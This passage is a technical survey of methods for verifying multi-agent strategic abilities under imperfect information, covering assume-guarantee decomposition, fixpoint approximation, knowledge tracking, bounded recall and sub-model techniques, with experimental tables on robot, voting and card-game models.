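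Splitting the goal takes more insight. Finkbeiner and Passing's certificate method gives each process the conjuncts that mention its outputs and those that mention no process's outputs. For the trains, this rule produces the split that fails, and the certificates have to supply the missing promises. Leaving out conjuncts can also go wrong with dominant strategies. Damm and Finkbeiner give two conditions that each have a dominant strategy, but their conjunction has none because it requires the process to predict an input. Leaving out conjuncts that mention no outputs is always safe, since the process cannot affect them.

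Mikulski and colleagues split one goal by guessing how the system behaves. A team of warehouse robots has to keep every robot's energy above zero until at least one package has reached the storage area. They guess that the first robot has enough energy to deliver a package alone, so they require it to eventually deliver one (F delivered) and require the others only to keep their own energy above zero forever. Together, these requirements are stronger than the original goal, provided that a robot without energy cannot make a delivery. If the guess is wrong, the check fails, and the user learns only that this division of labour does not work.

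### When "not proved" stands under a negation

It is often useful to prove that a team lacks some ability. In a small voting model from *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, a coercer can ensure that a voter eventually either has voted for the coercer's candidate or is punished. The coercer punishes the voter unless the voter hands over proof of the right vote. The designer of a voting system would want to prove that the coercer lacks this ability. If the assumption about the voter is too permissive, a check of the coercer's ability may fail, and anyone who read this failure as "false" would certify a system that allows coercion.

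Mikulski and colleagues run into this difficulty when they extend their rules to formulas with several ability statements. They work outwards from the innermost statement in the standard way and use a rule to find the states to mark with a new proposition p. They state that the resulting algorithm is sound.

This is true only if no ability statement stands under a negation. The rules can miss states where a statement is true, so the algorithm may mark too few states. Without negation, this does no harm, because any strategy that succeeds with the smaller set of marked states also succeeds with the correct one. With negation, the missing marks produce false proofs. Consider

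¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(GF x₁ = 1 ∧ GF x₂ = 1),

which says that the two trains cannot ensure that both use the tunnel infinitely often. If the user splits the inner goal in the obvious way, Rₖ fails to prove it and the initial state remains unmarked. The algorithm then evaluates ¬p as true and returns that the trains lack the ability, although they have it.

The same error can occur without a negation sign. "If the attackers ever have a joint strategy for breaking in, the alarm is on" has an ability statement on the left of an implication, which amounts to negating it. If the algorithm fails to mark a state where the attackers have such a strategy, it will not check whether the alarm is on there. Gurov and colleagues' test for agents with perfect recall is also reliable only when it succeeds, and they claim it only for the positive fragment of ATL, which excludes such formulas.

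We can repair the recursive method by using two tests for each ability statement, one to prove the ability and one to refute it. Where the statement occurs positively, we mark only the states where we have proved the ability. Where it occurs under a negation, we mark every state where we have not refuted it. A simple way to refute an ability is to show that the team would lack it even with perfect information. With these markings, a "yes" for the whole formula is reliable even when both tests leave some states undecided.

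Nested statements cause another difficulty for Rₖ. The outer application of the rule only works for goals about one member's variables, but p may not be one, because whether a team has an ability can depend on the state of the entire system. The user then has to find a condition that a member can read and that guarantees p or, if p is under a negation, guarantees that p is false.

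## What the experiments measured

Mikulski and colleagues tried both of their rules on a model of a factory in which robots carry packages from a production line to a storage area. They ran the checks in an extension of STV ("StraTegic Verifier"). STV stores every state and transition explicitly, so the size of a model largely determines whether STV can check it. *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) describes the extension, which lets a user load modules from a text file, divide them into groups, and check each group against an assumption.

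### Robots that deliver alone

Three numbers describe each configuration: the number of robots, the number of locations in the factory, and each robot's initial energy. The first tests concern the delivery goal from above, where R is the team of all robots:

⟨⟨R⟩⟩((energy_r > 0 for every r in R) U delivered).

As before, the first robot has to achieve F delivered and each of the others G energy > 0.

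Mikulski and colleagues ran two algorithms on the full model and on the smaller models, each of which combines one robot with its assumption. One algorithm is a depth-first search for a winning strategy, and the other is fixpoint approximation, which may end without an answer. The table lists running times in seconds and whether the approximation reached an answer, but not what the answer was.

| Robots, locations, energy | Full model: states | Search | Approximation | Decomposed: states | Search | Approximation |
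|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8,170 | < 0.01 | 0.6, inconclusive | 1,356 | < 0.01 | < 0.01, conclusive |
| 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | 0.02 | 13, inconclusive | 9,116 | < 0.01 | 0.5, conclusive |
| 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | timeout | timeout | 27,000 | < 0.01 | 3, conclusive |
| 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | – | – | 440,000 | < 0.01 | 58, conclusive |
| 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | – | – | 520,000 | timeout | timeout |

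With two robots, the search was fast on the full model. With three, it timed out on the full model but finished in under a hundredth of a second on the decomposed one. With four, it timed out on both.

The decomposed models still grow quickly as robots are added. With two locations and two units of energy, going from two robots to three multiplies the size of the full model by about 67 and that of the decomposed model by about 20. Adding a fourth robot multiplies the size of the decomposed model by about another 19. In these tests, decomposition made it possible to handle one more robot.

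### Whether the parts imply the goal

Mikulski and colleagues state that these parts together imply the team's goal. The first robot's part does not mention its energy, so the implication holds only under the condition given above, that a robot without energy cannot make a delivery.

Whether the condition is met depends on which actions use energy. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, describes a related factory model in which a robot loses one unit of energy for each tile it crosses. If unloading uses no energy, a robot could reach the storage area with zero energy and unload at the next step. It would achieve F delivered, but the team's goal would already have failed. The same could happen if a robot reached a charging station with zero energy, recharged, and delivered later.

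The gap probably did not affect these tests, because each robot in all five configurations starts with as many units of energy as there are locations. The shortest route between any two of L locations takes at most L − 1 moves. So if only moves use energy and the first robot starts at the production line, it can reach the storage area with at least one unit left while the others stand still.

If we instead give the first robot the goal (energy₁ > 0) U delivered, the robots' goals together imply the team's goal in every model. The new goal still concerns only that robot's variables, and a two-state automaton can detect a violation, just as one can for F delivered.

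### Fixpoint approximation

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* computes two bounds on the answer by adapting the backward search from games with perfect information. The bounds apply to subjective ability, which is the same as objective ability here if the robots recognise the starting state.

The upper bound holds if the team could force the goal with perfect information. If it fails, the team does not have the ability. The lower bound is a stricter condition than the ability itself, so if it holds, the team has the ability. If only the upper bound holds, the result is inconclusive.

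To compute the lower bound for a reachability goal F p, we first group the states into neighbourhoods. Two states belong to the same neighbourhood if a chain connects them in which each state and the next look the same to at least one member. The algorithm then builds a set Z of winning states:

1. Start with the states in which every member knows that p holds.
2. Add a whole neighbourhood if a single memoryless joint strategy leads from every state in it into Z, without leaving the neighbourhood before then.
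3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The algorithm can choose actions for each neighbourhood independently without conflict, because no team member confuses states from different neighbourhoods. Kurpiewski shows that a simpler version, which considers only the states that some member cannot tell from the current one, is wrong for teams. Those sets can overlap, so the algorithm may rely on two different actions for the same observation. For a single agent the sets cannot overlap, because they are its observation classes.

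The lower bound can miss a strategy even for one agent. Suppose that in the relay the agent itself picks the bit at the start and then cannot tell b0 from b1. It can win without memory by always picking 0 and naming 0. But the algorithm never adds the neighbourhood {b0, b1}, because naming 0 loses in b1 and the algorithm does not take into account that the agent's own strategy rules out b1. With perfect information the agent could win, so the result is inconclusive.

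This problem is much worse for teams. In the module models, each robot's choices depend only on its own local state. Suppose robot 1 is in local state x and robot 2 is in y. Robot 1 cannot tell (x, y) from (x, y′), and robot 2 cannot tell (x, y′) from (x′, y′). If all combinations of local states can occur, the pair's only neighbourhood is the entire model. The lower bound then requires a strategy that succeeds from every state, which is impossible because in some states both robots have run out of energy far from the storage area.

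When we check one robot against its assumption, a neighbourhood contains only the states in which that robot's local state is the same. This explains why the approximation became conclusive after the split into single robots. The computation is also faster for single agents, taking time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. For teams, it is NP-hard in the size of the largest neighbourhood.

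Results on the card game bridge confirm that the method suits single agents. Kurpiewski checked whether one player can win the last few tricks. The approximation gave a conclusive answer for all 20 random deals with four cards per player, where the models had about 618,000 states. MCMAS, which computes exact answers, usually timed out with two cards per player, where the models had about 350 states.

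The method can also succeed for teams, especially if the members know similar things. In Kurpiewski's factory, two robots have to get two machines to produce one item each and still have energy left. The approximation confirmed that, in a factory without a charging station, the robots can do this with nine units of energy each but not with five.

### Robots that work in pairs

For the second rule, which allows groups, Mikulski and colleagues placed half of the robots in one part of the factory and half in another. A robot may now have too little energy to get from the production line to the storage area, so each robot i in the first half works with a partner in the second half, robot i + n/2. The team has to ensure that every pair eventually has a delivery to its credit for good:

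⟨⟨R⟩⟩ FG (for each pair, one of its two robots has delivered).

The rule splits this into one FG goal per pair. Here the goals together are equivalent to the original, because if each of finitely many conditions eventually holds for good, there is a time after which they all hold.

| Robots, locations, energy | Full model: states | Decomposed: states | Search | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
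| 2, 3, 1 | 522 | same model | < 0.01 | < 0.01, inconclusive |
| 2, 4, 2 | 3,409 | same model | < 0.01 | < 0.01, inconclusive |
| 4, 3, 1 | out of memory | 48,000 | < 0.01 | 4, inconclusive |
| 6, 3, 1 | out of memory | 580,000 | 0.36 | 42, inconclusive |
| 8, 3, 1 | out of memory | timeout | – | – |

With two robots, the pair is the entire team, so the split changes nothing. With four and six robots, the search succeeded even though the full model did not fit into memory. The approximation was inconclusive every time. The two robots in a pair still observe different things, so the pair's neighbourhoods remain large no matter how many other robots we leave out.

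### One voter among many

The first tests of the method, which Mikulski and colleagues published in 2022, use the election example from above. Each voter votes for one of two candidates, decides whether to show the vote to the coercer, and then waits to see whether the coercer punishes her. The formula is

⟨⟨Voter₁⟩⟩G(voter 1 has not been punished, or has voted for candidate 1).

The voter can achieve this simply by voting for candidate 1, so the only difficulty is the size of the model. The table gives running times of the approximation in seconds, with a two-hour limit.

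| Voters | Full model: states | Approximation | Voter 1 with assumption: states | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | < 0.1 | 161 | < 0.1 |
| 3 | 12,200 | 0.8 | 1,127 | < 0.1 |
| 4 | 279,000 | 30 | 7,889 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.4 million | timeout | 55,200 | 8 |
| 6 | timeout | – | 386,000 | 135 |
| 7 | timeout | – | timeout | – |

For n voters, these sizes fit 23ⁿ states for the full model and 23 · 7ⁿ⁻¹ for the decomposed one. Each additional voter multiplies the size of the full model by 23 and that of the decomposed model by 7. The decomposed model omits the other voters' modules, but its coercer module still tracks each of those voters.

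Mikulski and colleagues wrote this assumption by hand. Kurpiewski and colleagues repeated the test for two to five voters with assumptions that STV+AGR generates automatically. The tool composes the modules within a chosen distance of the member, hides every variable the member does not read, and removes all inputs except those from the member. The resulting models had the same numbers of states as those built with the handwritten assumption, and the approximation took 11 seconds for five voters.

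The team in both voting tests is a single voter, so there was no team goal to split among members. The voting results therefore measure only how much computation an assumption saves. The factory results also test the step of inferring a team's ability from the abilities of its members.

Kurpiewski's thesis also checks one agent at a time, but differently from his assume-guarantee papers. It replaces the whole system with a "local model" that contains only the agent's local states. The local model has a transition from l to l′ if, in the full system, the others can make some moves that leave the agent in l, after which an event takes it to l′. A separate model checker, Uppaal, searches for such sequences of moves. Kurpiewski proves that if the approximation shows that an agent can force an F, G or U goal about its own state in the local model, the agent can also do so in the full system.

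The test case was a voter who wants to vote for candidate 1 without giving the coercer any proof. With five voters, the approximation took 2,659 seconds on the full model and under 0.01 seconds on the local one. The check on the full model reached the two-hour limit with six voters, while the check on the local model still took under 0.01 seconds with eight.

Most of the work now goes into building the local model, which took 29 seconds for six voters and 4,046 seconds for eight. Uppaal has to check whether the others can keep moving forever without the voter, and if they cannot, it has to search a large part of the system to confirm it. This problem largely disappears when voters may change their votes, and building the model then took about 19 seconds for any number of voters from two to nine.

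### Only memoryless strategies

All the assume-guarantee experiments searched for memoryless strategies. Kurpiewski and colleagues state this for STV+AGR, the tool that Mikulski and colleagues used for the factory, and the first voting tests were also limited to agents without recall. Whether a team has such a strategy is decidable in these experiments, and the tests measure how much time and memory the decomposition saves.

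A positive answer also holds under perfect recall, because an agent with memory can follow a memoryless strategy and produce the same outcomes. Kurpiewski points out that a negative answer from the approximation also holds. It means the team would fail even with perfect information, where recall makes no difference to ATL goals. But if the depth-first search finds no strategy, one with recall may still exist.

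The experiments did not include the reduction for perfect recall. Running it would require checking each member by tracking its knowledge sets, and a model with 27,000 states can have vastly more knowledge sets than states.

Perfect recall gives an agent no new strategies in models where its current state already records its past. Kurpiewski mentions bridge as an example. The same is true of the voting model without vote changes. The voter sets her vote, her report and her punishment status once each, in that order, so their current values determine everything that has happened to her. A factory robot's location, load and energy do not generally determine the route it took, so memory could matter there.

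## Tracking each member's knowledge, and other one-sided tests

A model checker that looks only for memoryless strategies can also find strategies that use memory if we first build the memory into the game. For one agent, the subset construction does this by turning knowledge sets into positions. *Knowledge-based strategies for multi-agent teams playing against Nature* (Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg, 2022) extends the construction to teams. The method tracks each member's knowledge separately and combines the results into a new game. The new game usually still has imperfect information, so a checker has to search it for a memoryless joint strategy.

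### Two robots and a cup of acid

In their example, two robots have to lift a cup of acid together. The game has five states: start, bad, good, win and spill. At the start both robots grab the cup, and Nature decides whether the grip is bad or good. Then:

- in bad, the grip becomes good if both squeeze, and the acid spills otherwise;
- in good, the grip stays good if both squeeze, the team wins if both lift, and the acid spills if only one of them lifts.

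Robot 0 has a sensor that shows whether the grip is good. Robot 1 has none, so it cannot tell bad from good, but it recognises the other three states. The construction has four steps:

1. **Projection.** Make a copy of the game for each member and keep only that member's actions. A transition stays in the copy if some action of the partner could produce it. In robot 1's copy, squeezing in bad can lead to good or to spill, because robot 0 might squeeze or lift.
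2. **Expansion.** Apply the subset construction to each copy.
3. **Composition.** Combine the expanded copies, so that each position consists of one knowledge set per member. Delete positions whose knowledge sets have no state in common, and transitions that match no transition of the original game.
4. **Partition.** Let each member observe its own knowledge set and nothing else.

Robot 0's knowledge sets all contain a single state. Robot 1 has the set {bad, good} after the grab. If it squeezes and the acid does not spill, robot 0 must have squeezed too, so robot 1 now has the set {good}. The combined game has six positions, three of which matter here:

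| Robot 0's set | Robot 1's set | If both squeeze | If both lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| {bad} | {bad, good} | both have {good} | spill |
| {good} | {bad, good} | both have {good} | win |
| {good} | {good} | both have {good} | win |

The original state good has become two positions, which differ in whether robot 1 knows that the grip is good.

### What success proves

If the team has a memoryless joint strategy in the expanded game, it has a finite-memory joint strategy in the original game, and therefore one with perfect recall. As in the single-agent case, each member runs a machine that stores the member's current knowledge set and takes the action assigned to that set.

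This works because the expanded game contains a counterpart of every original play that follows these machines. In the counterpart, the actual state always belongs to every member's knowledge set. So if all plays of the strategy succeed in the expanded game, all the original plays succeed too.

Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg prove this for reachability and safety goals that at least one member can observe. We can remove the restriction by adding an idle member who sees everything. The strategy still forces the goal, although possibly no real member will notice when the team has reached it.

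The idle member also rules out plays in the expanded game that could never happen in the original. Without it, if two states look alike to the whole team, the expanded game may enter a position through one of them and leave it through the other. A strategy that wins the original game can then fail because of such a play. Adding the idle member ensures that the team has a perfect-recall strategy in the expanded game exactly when it has one in the original. The method can then miss an ability only because it searches the expanded game for memoryless strategies.

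Gurov and colleagues adapt the construction to agents without a shared clock. An agent's knowledge set must then include every state the system could reach through events that don't involve the agent, such as a conversation between the coercer and another voter. Each agent's expansion is again a module, so existing tools for memoryless strategies can check the combined system. The theorem covers a single ability statement with any linear-time goal that does not contain X.

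They also show how to shrink the model with partial-order reduction, which leaves out some of the orders in which independent events can happen. Under perfect recall, formulas without X or nested ability statements have the same truth value in the smaller model as in the full one. The reduction doesn't make the problem decidable, but any later check can run on a smaller model.

### What failure does not prove

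The two robots can win the original game by grabbing, squeezing once and then lifting, which only requires them to count steps. Yet the expanded game has no memoryless winning strategy.

Robot 1 has to squeeze while its set is {bad, good}, since the grip might be bad. If the grip was bad, both robots have the set {good} after the squeeze, so robot 0 must lift at {good} for the team to win. But if the grip was good from the start, robot 0 already has the set {good} after the grab, so it lifts while robot 1 squeezes, and the acid spills. Robot 0 knows the state of the grip, but its knowledge set does not show whether robot 1 knows it.

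We can add this information by repeating the four steps on the expanded game. Robot 0's new knowledge sets contain positions of that game, and each position includes robot 1's old knowledge set. Robot 0 can now squeeze while robot 1 is unsure and lift once robot 1 knows that the grip is good. Robot 1 squeezes and lifts at the same times, so the team wins.

Each further round adds another level of knowledge, such as what robot 0 knows about what robot 1 knows about robot 0. A memoryless strategy found in one round always has a counterpart in the next, so any ability proved in one round can also be proved in later rounds. In some games, further rounds eventually produce nothing new. In the cup game, for example, the third round gives the same six positions with the same observations as the second. Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg point out that for such games we can decide whether the team has a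 winning strategy based on knowledge of any depth.

But a team may have the ability even if no such strategy exists. For example, we can change the two-person relay so that agent 1 can flash a lamp after seeing the bit. Agent 2 sees the flash, but the lamp is off again by the time agent 2 has to name the bit. The team can win if agent 1 flashes the lamp exactly when the bit is 1 and agent 2 remembers whether it saw a flash.

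The construction never finds this strategy. Projection allows agent 1 to flash for either bit, so agent 2 has the knowledge set {b0, b1} whether or not it saw a flash, and must name the same bit in both cases. Further rounds add nothing, because agent 1 sees everything and each round reproduces the original game. If agent 2's knowledge sets were computed using the agreed code, a flash would leave only b1. But they would then depend on the joint strategy, which is what the checker has to find. The modeller can avoid the problem in this game by storing the flash in the state and letting agent 2 observe it.

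Some safety games can be won only with infinite memory. The method finds only finite-memory strategies, so it cannot prove the team's ability in those games, no matter how many rounds it runs.

### The cost of the remaining check

With n states and m members, the expanded game has at most 2ⁿᵐ positions, or 16,384 for two members and seven states. An algorithm can check one ability statement with the goal F p, G p or p U q by guessing an action for each knowledge set and testing the result. This takes nondeterministic exponential time, and each further round can add another exponential.

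Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg suggest searching member by member. A memoryless strategy for one member assigns actions to that member's knowledge sets, so it is also a strategy in the smaller game from step 2. A checker can look in each member's smaller game for a strategy with at least one successful play, test the combined strategies in the full expanded game, and backtrack if they fail. The rule Rₖ is stricter because each member has to succeed in every play, however its partners behave.

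If the input describes the original system with n yes-or-no variables, there may be 2ⁿ states and almost 2 to the power 2ⁿ knowledge sets. Even without any expansion, checking memoryless abilities is P^NEXP-complete for such input, as He and colleagues proved. The earlier claim of NEXP-completeness was doubtful because ATL contains the negation of each of its formulas. Any class for which checking the whole logic is complete must therefore be closed under complement, and nobody knows whether NEXP is.

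For these compact descriptions, checking an objective ability to reach a goal in one step takes only polynomial space. Checking a subjective ability is P^NEXP-complete even for one-step goals, because the same plan has to work from every state that some member considers possible, and there may be exponentially many such states.

### Bounded recall with a third truth value

*Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, 2018) limits how far back the agents can remember. Under n-bounded recall, an agent's choice depends only on its last n observations, so n = 1 gives memoryless strategies. For each n, an algorithm can replace the states with sequences of up to n states and search for a memoryless strategy in the resulting model. With seven states and n = 5, there are up to 19,607 sequences.

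If the team succeeds with n-bounded recall, it also succeeds with perfect recall. If it fails, a larger n might help. To get reliable negative answers as well, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone give ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ one of three values:

- **true** if C has a joint strategy with n-bounded recall that guarantees γ;
- **false** if all the other agents together have such a strategy that guarantees that γ fails;
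- **undefined** in all other cases.

Both "true" and "false" remain correct under perfect recall. Extra memory cannot take a strategy away from either side, and it cannot help the team if the others can make γ fail whatever the team does. Negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "undefined" unchanged, so the method also works for nested ability statements and under negation, where Rₖ can lead to false proofs.

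The algorithm tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it gets a definite value. In the relay with one agent that sees the bit, n = 1 gives "undefined", because the agent cannot be sure of naming the right bit and Nature cannot make it name the wrong one. Setting n = 2 gives "true". It is also enough for the cup and for the relay with the flashing lamp, which no number of knowledge rounds can solve.

Knowledge sets do better in other games. Suppose Nature can delay the question in the one-agent relay for as long as it likes, and the agent only has to avoid giving a wrong answer. The agent needs to remember one bit, and its knowledge set preserves that bit during the delay. But with n-bounded recall, Nature can wait until the agent has forgotten the bit, so the value is "undefined" for every n and the algorithm never stops.

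The condition for "false" is also very strict. In the carriage example, robot 1 cannot force the carriage to stay put for the next step and robot 2 cannot force it to move. The value is therefore again "undefined" for every n, although trying robot 1's two actions would settle the question.

In Dima and Ţiplea's game, the three-valued method never returns "false", whether or not the Turing machine halts. Agent 3 cannot force the error state, because on any single branch the team might choose safe actions. By contrast, if the machine halts, the search through longer and longer plans will eventually confirm that the team lacks the ability.

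For a fixed n, the check is as hard as it is for memoryless strategies. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone place it in EXPTIME when n is part of the input. But their procedure guesses a strategy for a model that is exponentially large in n, which gives only a nondeterministic exponential bound.

### Parts of the model with perfect information

A third approach keeps perfect recall and searches for parts of the model in which the team can tell all states apart. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) implements this approach as an extension of MCMAS. *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Strategies* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) gives full proofs and adds a final stage that monitors the running system.

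The method first rewrites the formula so that negation applies only to basic propositions, and replaces each negated proposition with a new one. It then selects sets of states in which no member of the team confuses any two. Each set gives two sub-models, which differ in what happens when play leaves the set:

- In the negative sub-model, play moves to a state where no proposition holds. If the team can achieve its goal even so, it can achieve it in the full model.
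- In the positive sub-model, play moves to a state where every proposition holds. If the team fails even so, it also fails in the full model.

One of Ferrando and Malvone's examples is a Mars rover. Before it sets off, a mechanic checks one of three components and clears the rover or refuses. The rover cannot tell which component the mechanic is checking. Once cleared, it has to drive out, take a picture and return. It needs memory because it must first take the picture and then drive away from the same place.

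Suppose we keep only one of the three checks, along with the start and everything that follows. If the mechanic is on the team, the rover and the mechanic can choose this check and complete the mission without leaving the sub-model, so they can also do so in the full model. If the rover is alone, the mechanic can choose the same check and refuse clearance. The rover then fails even in the positive sub-model, so it cannot force the mission to succeed.

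When the sub-models settle only some of the ability statements inside a formula, the method marks the states where they are settled and uses ordinary model checking for the rest. The formula is true if the remaining temporal goal holds on every path of the full model, because any strategy then achieves it, and false if the goal holds on no path, because no strategy can achieve it. If the goal holds on some paths but not others, the method gives no answer. The procedure stays within doubly exponential time, as for ATL* with perfect information, but with k separate pairs of lookalike states there are already 2ᵏ ways to keep one state from each pair.

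The method works best when the team can avoid its uncertainty or when the uncertainty makes no difference. It fails on the one-agent relay, even if the agent sees the bit. A sub-model with perfect information can contain b0 or b1 but not both, and Nature can always choose the bit that leads out of it, so neither the negative nor the positive sub-model proves anything at the start. Ordinary model checking is also inconclusive, because some paths of the full game win and others lose. Remembering two observations or tracking knowledge for one round would have been enough to decide the case.

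If there is still no answer, the last stage of Catta and colleagues' procedure monitors the system while it runs. The monitor reports that the remaining goal has been met, that it can no longer be met, or that either outcome is still possible. A positive report applies only to that execution, and later executions may turn out differently.

### Which answers are conclusive

The table is for a single ability statement under perfect recall, with no ability statements inside its goal.

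| Test | If the test succeeds, does the team have the ability? | If it fails, does the team lack the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a memoryless strategy in the original game | yes | not necessarily |
| Check with perfect information or pooled observations | not necessarily | yes |
| Rₖ or Part | yes, for fair outcomes | not necessarily |
| Knowledge tracking, after any number of rounds | yes | not necessarily |
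| Bounded recall with three values | yes, if the value is "true" | yes if the value is "false", but not if it is "undefined" |
| Sub-models and ordinary model checking | yes, if the result is "true" | yes if the result is "false", but not if there is no answer |
| Runtime monitoring of the remaining goal | not necessarily | not necessarily |
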